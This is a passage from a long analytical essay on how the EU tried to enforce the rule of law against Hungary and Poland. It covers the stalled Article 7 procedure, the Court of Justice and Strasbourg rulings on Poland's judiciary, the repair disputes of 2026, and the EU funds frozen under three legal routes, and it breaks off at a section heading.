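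Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán the following April. By the end of the month, Fidesz's members of the European Parliament had asked for the case to be closed immediately, as Magyar Nemzet's *Brussels Abuses Its Power, Fidesz-KDNP Lawmakers Take Action* (2026) reported. The new government wanted the same thing. On 16 June it told ministers what it was doing about the concerns in Parliament's proposal, but the Council of the EU's record of the meeting, *General Affairs Council, 16 June 2026* (2026), mentions no decision. A few days later Magyar announced that he and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had agreed that the case should end by autumn. Metsola, however, said that Parliament was still assessing whether there were grounds to close it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026).

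The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other Hungarian groups had warned that month that closing the procedure would be premature, because the government was only weeks old and most of its promises had not yet become bills. They also pointed out that the government had a two-thirds majority of its own, and that democracy could not depend on the self-restraint of whoever held one.

The EPP, Parliament's centre-right group and its largest, disagrees, arguing in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026) that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's core values, so proceedings over past violations should end. Parliament planned a fact-finding mission for late October, and Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads the file, told Genovese that she expected to report in early 2027. One criterion on her checklist is the repeal of a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality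 and gender transition. When Genovese wrote, the government had not repealed it or said it would.

The Socialists resisted closing the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in December, demanding further democratic reforms. By then the question had become tied to talks over who would hold Parliament's senior posts in the second half of its term, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026). Euronews' *A szocialisták megkaszthatják a 7. cikk szerinti eljárás lezárását* (2026) reports that several Green and liberal members sided with the Socialists.

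The effect of the Socialists' resistance depends on the voting rule. Genovese puts the threshold at 480 of Parliament's 719 members, but Article 354 requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so that figure is correct only if every member votes for or against. The EPP has 184 members and the three groups to its right have almost 200. If all of them voted to close the case, their roughly 384 votes would be enough if no more than about 192 members voted against. The Socialists might therefore let the motion pass by abstaining, because the 2021 ruling against Hungary excluded abstentions from the votes cast.

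### Why the Council never voted

The unanimity rule explains why neither country lost its votes. It does not directly explain why the Council failed to find a clear risk, which required only 21 governments. bne IntelliNews attributes the deadlock to insufficient support among the member states. Without a vote, the level of support is unknown, but a declaration against Hungary's new restrictions on Pride marches gives some idea. Twenty member states signed it on 27 May 2025, the day of the eighth hearing. Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, and five others did not. Those six governments would have been just enough to block a finding, although signing a declaration is much easier than voting to condemn a fellow member.

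The unanimity rule may still have indirectly discouraged governments from voting for a finding of clear risk. The finding carries no penalty, and everyone knew that an ally of Hungary would veto the next stage. A government that voted for it could therefore expect a quarrel with Budapest and little benefit. A failed vote would have been worse, since Orbán could have presented it as an acquittal.

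Control of the agenda played only a small part. The Council presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and Hungary held it in the second half of 2024. JURIST's *European Parliament urges Council* (2024) noted beforehand that the state holding the presidency sets the agenda. The seventh hearing took place on 25 June 2024, days before Hungary took over, and the eighth took place 11 months later. But Hungary held the presidency for only six months of an eight-year case, and under the Council's rules of procedure a majority of its members can oblige any presidency to hold a vote.

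The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen puts more weight on party politics. In *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* (2020), he argues that the EU is just partisan enough to protect autocrats. European parties gain from shielding a national leader who wins them seats, while voters in other countries know too little about the alliance to punish them for it. EU subsidies then help the leader reward his supporters, and free movement lets discontented citizens emigrate when they might otherwise have voted against him.

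Fidesz belonged to the EPP until March 2021, and its seats could matter. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, whose party is in the EPP, won Parliament's vote for Commission president with nine votes to spare. Fidesz said its 13 members had supported her. The order of the two Article 7 cases also fits Kelemen's argument. Hungary's government began to rewrite the rules in 2010 and Poland's in 2015, yet the Commission acted first against Poland, whose ruling party sat with a smaller group. Another possible reason is that Poland made its changes by ordinary statute, so they were easier to fault in law.

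The period after Fidesz left the EPP in 2021 is a better test of whether party protection explains the Council's inaction. The EPP turned against its former member. When Parliament's civil liberties committee approved a severe report on Hungary in November 2025 by 51 votes to 21, all the EPP's members on the committee supported it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs once again condemn breaches in Hungary*. Party protection probably slowed the case in its early years, but the Council did no more after 2021 than before.

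Party interest appears again in the dispute over closing the case. Genovese writes that the EPP wants a political victory for Tisza, now a member party. EPP sources told Euronews that the Socialists had hardened their position because Klára Dobrev, a left-wing Hungarian politician, had lobbied them. Both sides have reasons that have little to do with Strik's checklist, though this doesn't prove either group wrong about Hungary.

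Governments' reluctance to judge one another seems the best explanation for the years after 2021. Ministers meet every month and need each other's votes on other matters. Hungary could veto foreign policy decisions, including aid to Ukraine and sanctions against Russia, and Parliament complained in a 2025 resolution that Hungary had used its veto to extract concessions on the rule of law. A minister who voted for a finding would face any retaliation, while most of the benefit would go to people in Hungary, who could not vote for that minister. The precedent might also be used later against the governments that had set it.

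### Whether the hearings helped

Defenders of the Council say that it kept Hungary under scrutiny. In a debate on 2 April 2025 (European Parliament, 2025), the Polish presidency said that the Council was still examining media independence, freedom of assembly and civil society, and it recommended "open dialogue" with Hungary. Poland had itself been subject to the procedure a year and a half earlier. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee also saw some value in the procedure, because it covers problems that no other EU procedure can deal with.

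The hearings did not change the Orbán government's conduct. Denmark's Europe minister, Marie Bjerre, who chaired the ninth, said afterwards that Hungary still rejected the concerns and considered the procedure politically motivated, according to Agence Europe's *“Hungary continues to reject concerns”, laments Marie Bjerre*. Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian liberal member of Parliament, wrote that the dialogue had "clearly led to no change in Hungary". The hearings also put little public pressure on Hungary, because ministers met behind closed doors. The Council of the EU wrote a report on the May 2025 hearing, *Values of the Union* (2025), but the register entry marks it "LIMITE", meaning its circulation is restricted.

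Hungary had some reason to complain of political motives, since party groups bargain openly over such cases, but one version of the complaint is wrong. In bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*, a Fidesz member, Csaba Dömötör, says that Parliament drafted a report to discredit Hungary before every general election. Parliament adopted its 2018 and 2022 reports in September of those years, five months after Hungary had voted, and only the 2025 report came before an election.

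The procedure was most useful after Orbán lost the election. It gave the new government a long list of specific complaints to answer and gave Parliament criteria for judging the answers. But this benefit depended on Hungarian voters electing a government willing to respond.

### Changing the voting rule

In September 2023 a group of experts convened by France and Germany recommended letting four-fifths of the member states, rather than all of them, find a serious and persistent breach. They also wanted deadlines, and automatic sanctions if a breach continued for five years. Two months later Parliament proposed treaty amendments that would end the unanimity requirement and let the Court of Justice decide whether a breach exists.

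A four-fifths rule would have made the pact between Poland and Hungary ineffective, because blocking a finding would have taken six governments. Unanimity still has some merit. A state without votes must obey new EU laws that its government had no part in making, and its citizens bear the consequences whether or not they supported that government. A lower threshold would also make it easier for a large majority to punish a government that is merely unpopular.

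Changing Article 7's voting rules requires a treaty amendment, which every member state has to ratify, including any state that expects to be accused. Article 353 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union rules out using the treaties' shortcut for replacing unanimity with majority voting. The existing members have more power over countries that still want to join. A headline in Euronews' *I socialisti non vogliono chiudere la procedura UE contro l'Ungheria* (2026) announces clauses in Montenegro's accession meant to prevent "new Orbáns".

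Even if the member states agreed to lower the threshold, the change would apply to a stage that neither case reached. The Council could already have found a clear risk by a four-fifths majority, but it never held the vote. A deadline for that first vote would do more, because each government would have to take a position that its voters could see.

### A Copenhagen Commission

In *Safeguarding Democracy inside the EU* (2013), Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, proposed that a "Copenhagen Commission", rather than governments, should first judge whether a member state was dismantling democracy. The name refers to the democratic conditions that the EU set for candidate countries at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. The EU checks candidates against these conditions before they join but has no equivalent check afterwards. The new body, made up of legal experts and experienced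 politicians, would monitor every member state. If it found that a government was dismantling democracy, the European Commission would have to impose a penalty, such as a fine or a cut in subsidies.

An independent body would have some advantages over the Council. Its members would not need Hungary's vote on sanctions against Russia, and would have less reason to protect an ally in Parliament. It could also judge a constitution as a whole instead of article by article. Constant monitoring of all member states would weaken the complaint that the EU singles out governments it dislikes.

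The proposal leaves open who would appoint the experts. If governments chose them, party families would bargain over the seats. Otherwise, the accused state would question the experts' right to judge it. Much of the monitoring also exists already. The Venice Commission issues opinions, and since 2020 the European Commission has published yearly reports on the rule of law in each member state. The European Parliament's November resolution (2025) cites the European Commission's finding that Hungary had made no progress on any of the previous year's key recommendations except one.

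By 2025, the Council had plenty of expert criticism of Hungary. A Copenhagen Commission would add something important only if its findings led to a penalty without a further political decision, and governments that would not hold a vote on a warning are unlikely to give up control over sanctions. In 2020 they did accept a narrower arrangement, which lets them withhold EU money by qualified majority. They might prefer a modest version of Müller's idea, in which an adverse finding would oblige the Council to vote within, say, six months on whether a clear risk exists. Twenty-one governments would still have to agree, but the Council could no longer avoid the question by holding another hearing.

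## Poland 2015–2026: two European courts against a captured judiciary

Law and Justice won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm in October 2015, the first single-party majority since the end of communism. Amending the constitution would have required 307 votes if every deputy voted, so the party remade the courts by ordinary statute while the constitution's protections for judicial independence stayed in force. The main obstacle was the Constitutional Tribunal, whose 15 judges can strike down statutes that breach the constitution. If friendly judges controlled the Tribunal, a simple majority could do much of what normally requires a two-thirds vote.

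### The Constitutional Tribunal

The dispute began when the previous government overreached. The Sejm elects the Tribunal's judges for nine-year terms, five of which were due to end in November and December 2015. Shortly before the election, the outgoing Sejm, led by the centrist Civic Platform, chose all five successors, although two of the seats would become vacant only after the new Sejm had met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of them. The new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in within days.

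The Tribunal ruled that three of the old Sejm's choices were lawful, so only two of the new judges could take their seats. Law and Justice refused to accept this, according to political scientist Aleks Szczerbiak's *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (2026). Poles call the three judges who took seats that were already filled *dublerzy*, or understudies.

In late December 2015 parliament required the Tribunal to hear cases in the order they arrived and, in most cases that tested a statute, to sit with at least 13 judges and decide by a two-thirds majority. The Tribunal struck down these rules on 9 March 2016. The government refused to publish the judgment in the official journal. On the usual reading of the constitution, the judgment could not take effect until it appeared there.

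Law and Justice filled further seats as they fell vacant. In December 2016 Duda appointed one of its nominees, Julia Przyłębska, as the Tribunal's president. Only six judges had taken part in the vote that put her forward, according to *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

### The Venice Commission's advice

Poland's own foreign minister asked the Venice Commission for an opinion in December 2015. The commission adopted one on 11 March 2016, less than three months after parliament had passed the new rules. It concluded that the rules together would make the Tribunal too slow to be useful, which would endanger democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It asked the government to publish the Tribunal's judgment and the Sejm to respect the ruling on the three seats. It also blamed the previous majority for its part in the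 dispute over appointments.

Unlike in Hungary, the Venice Commission could assess a statute against the country's own constitution, but this made no difference. Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government maintained that the Tribunal's judges had ignored the statute in force when they met, so their decision of 9 March was not a judgment. In July, parliament passed a new law on the Tribunal, which dropped some of the restrictions and kept others. The government boycotted the October session at which the Venice Commission criticised that law too. Poland had requested the commission's advice and received it promptly, and it faced no penalty for ignoring it.

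### The judicial council and the Supreme Court

The National Council of the Judiciary nominates Poland's judges, and the president appoints them. Fifteen of the council's 25 members are judges, and until 2018 other judges chose them. A statute of December 2017 gave the Sejm the power to choose them and cut short the terms of the sitting members.

A second statute lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. It applied to 27 of the 72 judges then serving, including the court's First President, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year constitutional term ran until 2020. A judge who wanted to stay could ask the president of Poland for permission, which the president could refuse without giving reasons.

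The same statute created a Disciplinary Chamber within the Supreme Court that could punish judges throughout the country. Politicians chose the new council, which nominated new judges, including all the chamber's members.

### How the Court of Justice gained jurisdiction

In 2012 the European Commission saw no EU rule on judicial independence that it could use against Hungary. On 27 February 2018 the Court of Justice established such a rule in a case about Portuguese judges' salaries.

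Portugal had cut public sector pay during its debt crisis, and a judges' union challenged the cuts on behalf of members of the Court of Auditors. Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union requires member states to provide effective legal protection wherever EU law applies. The Court of Justice reasoned that national courts provide most of this protection and can do so only if they are independent. Any national court that might have to rule on EU law must therefore be independent, whatever the case before it concerns.

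Portugal won because the cuts were temporary and applied to many other public employees. The judgment, known as *Portuguese Judges*, therefore gave no government an immediate reason to resist it, though many lawyers saw it as preparation for a case against Poland. The Court had turned a general treaty article into a duty that covered nearly every court in the Union and that the Commission could enforce.

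### The order that restored the Supreme Court's judges

The older Supreme Court judges had to retire in early July 2018. Gersdorf kept coming to work, saying her term was still running. The European Commission sued on 2 October, in Case C-619/18, and asked for an interim order, which binds a state until the final judgment. The Court of Justice's vice-president granted it on 19 October, before Poland had replied. The order required Poland to let the judges return on their old terms and to stop appointing their replacements.

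The judges went back to work within days. In November parliament passed a law that restored them and treated their service as unbroken. The law took effect on 1 January 2019. Poland then asked the Court to drop the case, but the Court gave judgment on 24 June 2019.

Like Hungary in 2012, Poland said that it was aligning judges' retirement with the general pension age and improving the balance of ages on the court. The Court of Justice doubted this, partly because the government's explanation of the bill suggested that it wanted to remove a particular group of judges. The Court also objected to the president's unlimited discretion over who could stay. Poland answered that the organisation of national courts was its own affair. The Court agreed, but held that a state must respect EU law when it exercises its own powers.

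Hungary's judges had no interim order to protect their posts in 2012. Poland's judges got one less than four months after the retirements, while Gersdorf still had no permanent successor.

### Disciplinary cases and the daily fine

Several Polish courts suspended their own cases and asked the Court of Justice what EU law required, rather than relying only on the European Commission to sue. In November 2019 the Court replied with a test for deciding whether a court such as the Disciplinary Chamber was independent. Poland's Supreme Court applied the test the following month. It found that the judicial council was "not an impartial and independent body", according to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026).

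Parliament responded with what opponents called the "muzzle law". From February 2020 a judge who questioned another judge's appointment could face disciplinary proceedings. The law was meant to stop the domestic judges who were carrying out the European court's rulings. One of them, Paweł Juszczyszyn, had asked to see who had supported the candidates for the new council. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended him in February 2020.

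The Commission had already challenged the disciplinary system in Case C-791/19. In April 2020 the Court ordered the chamber to stop hearing disciplinary cases against judges. The chamber read the order narrowly and continued to lift judges' immunity from prosecution, which also allowed it to suspend them. In its final judgment on 15 July 2021, the Court found that the chamber was not independent and that the disciplinary system exposed judges to punishment for the content of their decisions, including a decision to refer a question to the Court of Justice.

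In a separate case on the muzzle law, C-204/21, the Court ordered Poland on 14 July 2021 to suspend parts of the law and the chamber's remaining work on immunity. Poland did not comply, and on 27 October the Court fined it €1 million a day. The government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU payments.

In July 2022 Poland abolished the Disciplinary Chamber and replaced it with a Chamber of Professional Responsibility, whose members the president picked from a larger group drawn by lot. The Court accepted this as partial compliance and halved the fine in April 2023. The fine stopped accruing with the final judgment on 5 June 2023, when the total was more than €550 million. Juszczyszyn and other suspended judges had returned to work by then. The judicial council, which had nominated the Disciplinary Chamber's members, continued as before.

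### Strasbourg: from a turf grower to Lech Wałęsa

The Strasbourg court reviewed the same institutions under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives people a right to a hearing before an independent tribunal established by law. Someone who lost a case could therefore argue that the judge had not been entitled to decide it.

Xero Flor, a lawn turf grower, wanted full compensation for damage by wild animals. It asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the rules that limited its claim, and a panel of five discontinued the case. One of the five had been elected to a seat that was already filled. In May 2021, in the first international judgment on the appointments of 2015, the Strasbourg court held that his election had breached Polish law so seriously that the panel was not a tribunal established by law.

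Jan Grzęda, an administrative judge, was serving a four-year term on the judicial council when the 2017 statute ended it early. Like András Baka in Hungary, he could not challenge this in court. The Grand Chamber found a violation in March 2022. It also described the successive reforms as a single effort to weaken judicial independence.

The last of the three cases concerned Lech Wałęsa, the former president and leader of the Solidarity trade union. In 2011 he had won a defamation suit against a man who had accused him of informing for the communist secret police. Nearly nine years later the prosecutor general, who was also the justice minister, used a new "extraordinary appeal" to reopen the case. In 2021 another new Supreme Court chamber, whose members the remade council had nominated, overturned Wałęsa's victory.

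The Strasbourg court found for Wałęsa on 23 November 2023 and treated his complaint as a pilot case, a procedure for defects that produce many similar applications. Almost 500 others about the Polish reforms were pending. The court told Poland to restore the council's independence, settle the status of the judges the council had nominated and of their rulings, and restrict the extraordinary appeal. These instructions were far broader than the remedy in Baka's case. The outgoing government had shown no intention of carrying them out, but Donald Tusk's coalition took office three weeks later.

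### The Tribunal answers back

By 2021 Law and Justice controlled Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and used it to contest the European rulings. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki asked the Tribunal to examine the EU Treaty. On 7 October 2021, in case K 3/21, it held that Article 19 and other provisions breached the Polish constitution insofar as they allowed the Court of Justice to review judicial appointments or allowed Polish judges to disregard national law. Seven weeks later, in case K 6/21, it responded to *Xero Flor* by holding that it was not a "tribunal" under Article 6 of the Convention, because it examined laws rather than individual disputes, and that the Strasbourg court could not review the election of its members.

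K 3/21 rests on a serious argument about the limits of EU power. The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and no treaty article gives it power to organise national courts. Poland's constitution allows the state to transfer powers in certain matters and describes itself as the supreme law. On this view, if the Court of Justice stretches Article 19 to cover the appointment of Polish judges, it takes a power Poland never gave, and Polish institutions need not obey. Germany's constitutional court had taken a similar position in 2020, when it refused to follow a Court of Justice judgment on bond purchases by the European Central Bank.

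In *Portuguese Judges*, the Court of Justice did read a good deal into Article 19, a short provision. The governments that ratified it probably did not expect it to reach nearly every judge in Europe, and the Commission itself had not used it that way against Hungary. But Poland agreed to provide effective legal protection, and a government cannot keep that promise if it decides who the judges are and punishes them for their rulings. Other states also have an interest, because their courts hand over suspects to Poland under the European arrest warrant. In 2018 an Irish judge asked the Court of Justice whether she still could. If each national court fixed the limits of EU law for itself, the law would differ from one country to the next.

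The Tribunal had taken a more consistent position in 2005. It also put the constitution above EU law then, but said that a conflict would leave Poland three choices: amend the constitution, seek a change in EU law, or leave the Union. K 3/21 treated disobeying EU law as a fourth choice. The ruling's authority was weak in any case, because people appointed to seats that were already lawfully filled took part in it, and because it protected the Tribunal and the judicial council from the courts that had questioned their legitimacy.

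The European Commission sued Poland over its Constitutional Tribunal in 2023, and the Court of Justice decided Case C-448/23 on 18 December 2025. By then Tusk's government had accepted the Commission's complaints. The Court held that the Tribunal had breached EU law by rejecting its authority, and that a state could not use its constitutional identity to avoid providing effective judicial protection. It also found that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of the three appointments of December 2015 and the choice of its president a year later.

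The judgment filled a gap, since no European court had ruled on the enlargement of Hungary's Constitutional Court, but it came ten years after the appointments it condemned.

### Why the 2018 order worked

Financial pressure does not explain why Poland obeyed the 2018 order and resisted the later ones. The Court imposed no fine in 2018, although in 2017 it had threatened Poland with one of at least €100,000 a day over logging in the Białowieża forest. In 2021 it fined Poland €1 million a day while the EU was also withholding recovery funds, yet Poland took nine months to abolish the Disciplinary Chamber. Clarity does not explain the difference either, because the 2021 orders were no harder to understand than the 2018 one.

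The later rulings were much harder to accept. In 2018 the government had to take back some two dozen judges, most of whom would reach 70 within a few years anyway, and it kept the judicial council, the new chambers and the Tribunal. The later rulings called into question how the council had nominated every new judge since 2018, and full compliance would have ended the party's influence over the courts. Poland's response in 2022 fits this explanation. It gave up one chamber, let the president choose the members of its successor, and left the council unchanged.

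Timing also helped in 2018. The order arrived two days before local elections, with European and national elections due the next year, and the opposition was warning that Law and Justice would take Poland out of an EU that most Poles wanted to stay in. In 2021 the next national election was two years away. The government's majority also depended on the small party of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, who opposed concessions to Brussels, and the Tribunal could now supply a legal reason for refusing to comply.

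These explanations overlap, and one country's history cannot separate them cleanly. How much a government must give up to obey seems the most important factor, because it also explains why Hungary, like Poland, made concessions where it could keep its appointees. If so, an interim order is most useful in the first months, when a government can still retreat without giving up much.

### Repair under a hostile president

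After the 2023 election, Tusk's coalition could pass bills but lacked the three-fifths majority in the Sejm needed to override a presidential veto. President Duda sent the coalition's first bills on the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal for review. Karol Nawrocki, who won the presidency in 2025 with Law and Justice's support, has used his veto.

In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have restored judges' power to choose the council's judicial members. He proposed his own bill and did not rule out a referendum, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026). The coalition then filled the council under the existing law. The old members' terms ended on 12 May, and three days later the Sejm elected 15 judges, 13 of them nominated by the governing parties, according to Rzeczpospolita's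 *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026).

This repair has been the least disputed. The president's representative on the council, Grzegorz Ksepko, said in Rzeczpospolita's *„To nie jest żadna nowa KRS”* (2026) that it was still unsettled whether some members had been properly elected, but that he saw no reason to stop working there. Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026) reports that the council's new chair, Dariusz Zawistowski, is trying to rejoin the European network of judicial councils, which expelled his predecessors for lack of independence.

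But politicians still choose the council. The European courts had objected to parliamentary choice only in combination with other defects, such as the early end of the previous members' terms. The coalition avoided that defect by waiting for the current terms to end. A future Law and Justice majority could fill the council with its own candidates in the same way.

### Two leaderships at the Tribunal

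For two years the coalition left vacancies on the Tribunal unfilled. It also stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, a tactic the Venice Commission had criticised in 2016. By late 2026 the government had withheld 85 of them, according to Notes From Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). The Sejm began electing new judges in March 2026 and had chosen eight by September. Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, citing their qualifications or the way the Sejm had elected them. The five took their oaths before a notary and sent them to his office. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, who had been a deputy justice minister under Law and Justice, would not seat them.

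On 30 October the eight entered the building. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes how one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, declared the leadership incapable of acting and took charge under a rule that favours the judge with the longest judicial experience. She suspended Święczkowski and his deputy. Nawrocki, who was flying to Africa, turned back and went straight to the court, where riot police faced several hundred protesters, according to *Poland's president accuses Tusk of forced takeover of country's top court* (The Straits Times, 2026). He called the events a forcible takeover. Tusk said restoring the rule of law was "difficult, at times even painful".

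The eight met on 3 November and went ahead with disciplinary proceedings against Święczkowski. The Tribunal's general assembly needs two-thirds of its judges, normally ten of 15, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Szczerbiak explains that supporters of the eight left the two suspended leaders and the last remaining understudy out of the count. That reduced the total to 12 and the number required to eight.

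Later that month the eight judges suspended Święczkowski for a further 12 months. He called them "robed usurpers", according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). On 4 December they agreed to divide the backlog of cases among the judges in alphabetical order, Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports.

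The government's case is stronger on the oath than on the quorum. If a president can keep a judge off the Tribunal by declining to hear an oath, he gains a veto over a choice the constitution gives to the Sejm. Duda had used such a refusal to start the crisis in 2015. Jaraczewski calls the oath largely ceremonial and the new judges duly elected. The quorum, however, depends on a suspension ordered by someone whose own seat is in dispute. The Sejm also chose Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk, which made it harder for the coalition to present the new Tribunal as neutral.

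On 18 November the Supreme Court sided with Nawrocki. It held that only judges who have taken the oath in the president's presence can issue a valid ruling, and that the Tribunal's rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, replied that this resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it. Szczerbiak fears a lasting "legal dualism", in which a court's authority depends on which party one supports.

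The government relies heavily on the European judgments in this dispute. They support its view that the old Tribunal was defective, but they don't specify who may suspend its president or whether eight judges are enough. European judges can find that a body is not a lawful court without setting out how to create one, and Polish politicians have filled this gap with whatever powers they held.

### The 3,000 judges

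About 3,000 judges got their posts through the council as it stood between 2018 and 2026. Some had just finished their training and had no other way into the profession, while others accepted promotions that colleagues had refused on principle. They have decided a great many ordinary cases, and the parties have since remarried, sold houses or repaid loans.

The Venice Commission had held Tusk's government to the same standards as the previous one. In October 2024 it advised that parliament should not cancel all the appointments at once by statute. It accepted that the law could sort judges into groups, but it wanted an independent body to assess them, with a right of appeal to a court.

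The Sejm passed a bill on these judges and their rulings on 22 October 2026, by 231 votes to 200 with six abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm za ustawą praworządnościową. Reforma Żurka skazana na weto Karola Nawrockiego* (2026). Overriding a veto would take 263 votes at the same turnout. Nawrocki vetoed the bill at the end of November, saying it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's authority to appoint them, Notes From Poland reports. The first objection has some force for judges at the start of their careers. The second omits that, under the constitution, the president appoints judges on the council's nomination, so a defect in the council also affects the appointment.

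In October Nawrocki had also vetoed a law on how Poland carries out Strasbourg judgments, according to ma.hu's *Lengyel elnöki vétó az emberi jogi ítéletek ügyében*. The law's sponsors had pointed to the growing number of judgments against Poland still awaiting implementation. Poland cannot fully carry out one of them, *Wałęsa*, without a statute, because it requires Poland to settle the status of the new judges.

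Some Polish judges think the president's veto saved the courts from paralysis, while others expect fines of many millions, as Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026) reports. The government that tried to comply and taxpayers would pay any fine, not the president who blocked the law.

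## Withholding EU money from Hungary and Poland

The Court of Justice's daily fines on Poland came to a little over €550 million. The EU funding that Poland could not draw peaked at €136.3 billion, nearly 250 times as much. Hungary could not draw €32.3 billion. Both funding totals come from *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim*, an article in the law journal European Papers. No other external guarantor in Europe could impose a financial loss of this size.

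Kirst, a scholar of EU law, traces the idea of making EU funding conditional on the rule of law to the European Commission's justice department, where officials took it up in 2017 because Article 7 and similar procedures were not working. Governments had been unwilling to condemn a fellow member, but those that paid most into the budget had their own reasons to object if that member misused their money.

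### Three legal routes

The EU withheld the money under three different laws, each with its own test, though news reports often treat it as one sum.

| Route | Who decides | What justifies withholding money | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality Regulation | The Council, by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission | A breach of the rule of law that harms the EU budget or seriously risks harming it | €6.3 billion | Never used |
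| Enabling conditions for cohesion funds | The Commission alone | The state does not meet the preconditions for funding, such as respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | €21.9 billion | €76.5 billion |
| Recovery fund milestones | The Council approves a national plan, and the Commission checks whether the state has carried it out | The state has not made the reforms listed in its plan | €10.4 billion | €59.8 billion |

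Hungary's figures add up to more than €32.3 billion because the €6.3 billion is also part of the €21.9 billion. The EU had frozen that portion twice, so Hungary had to satisfy two tests to recover it.

A qualified majority under the Conditionality Regulation means 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The accused state can vote, which it cannot do under Article 7, but it has no veto. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of the population, so their pact to protect each other could not block a decision.

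Cohesion funds pay for roads, schools and similar projects, mostly in poorer regions. The enabling conditions attached to these funds favour the Commission, because it can withhold payment without a vote and the state has to show that it qualifies. Once a state reports that it has made the necessary reforms, the Commission has three months to reassess.

The recovery fund was a temporary programme of grants and loans the EU set up after the Covid-19 pandemic. Each government negotiated a plan with the Commission, which could require reforms of the courts or anti-corruption bodies as "milestones". A state that meets its milestones may still fail the Charter test for cohesion funds, because the milestones need not cover every defect in its courts.

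Press estimates of the money's size relative to Hungary's economy vary widely. *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels* (Zsiros, 2026) puts the €16.4 billion still at stake in May 2026 at 13 per cent of GDP, but the actual share is a little over 8 per cent, based on Eurostat's 2023 GDP figure of just under €200 billion. On the same basis, the full €32.3 billion was about 16 per cent of GDP. Poland's €136.3 billion was about 18 per cent of its GDP of roughly €750 billion.

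These percentages compare several years of funding with one year's GDP. Spread over a seven-year budget, Hungary's €32.3 billion is a little over 2 per cent of GDP a year. Part of the recovery money was also in loans, which a state has to repay.

### Why the Conditionality Regulation is about money

In 2018 the Commission proposed withholding funds from states with "general deficiencies" in the rule of law. The treaties gave it no obvious power to do this outside Article 7, with its unanimity rule. The Commission relied instead on the EU's power to set financial rules for its budget. The Council's lawyers objected that a general penalty would circumvent Article 7.

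Governments and Parliament answered the objection by narrowing the law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), a breach counts only if it affects the budget, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". The regulation lists where such a breach may occur:

- the authorities that spend EU money, especially when they award public contracts
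- auditors and financial controllers
- the investigation and prosecution of fraud and corruption
- the courts that review these bodies
- cooperation with the EU's anti-fraud office and its public prosecutor

Much of what Fidesz did after 2010 falls outside this list. Requiring a party to field more constituency candidates before it can run a national list does no evident harm to the EU budget, and neither does requiring a two-thirds majority to change pensions. A packed constitutional court might count, but only if it prevented proper review of how the state spent EU money. The EU could more easily penalise a democratic government that rigged its public contracts than one that made these constitutional and electoral changes.

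Hungary and Poland still thought the regulation dangerous enough that they blocked the EU's entire seven-year budget and the recovery fund in November 2020. They gave way in December, after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The regulation applied from January 2021, but the Commission did not invoke it until 27 April 2022, just over three weeks after Orbán won his fourth election in a row.

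Hungary and Poland argued that the EU had no power to pass the regulation, that the regulation circumvented Article 7, and that "the rule of law" was too vague a standard for a financial penalty. The Court rejected all three arguments on 16 February 2022, in Cases C-156/21 and C-157/21. It reasoned that the EU cannot be sure a state is spending EU money properly if prosecutors ignore fraud or judges are not independent, so rules against these dangers are financial rules. It found no circumvention of Article 7, because Article 7 punishes breaches of the EU's values, whereas the regulation protects the budget, and measures under it must end once the budget is safe, even if the breach continues. The Court also held that the standard was not too vague, because the principles of the rule of law were familiar from its own case law and from traditions that the member states shared.

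The reasoning is persuasive, but it confirms how narrow the regulation is. Hungary could in principle have recovered the €6.3 billion by cleaning up its public contracts, without changing its constitution.

### How €6.3 billion became €4.2 billion

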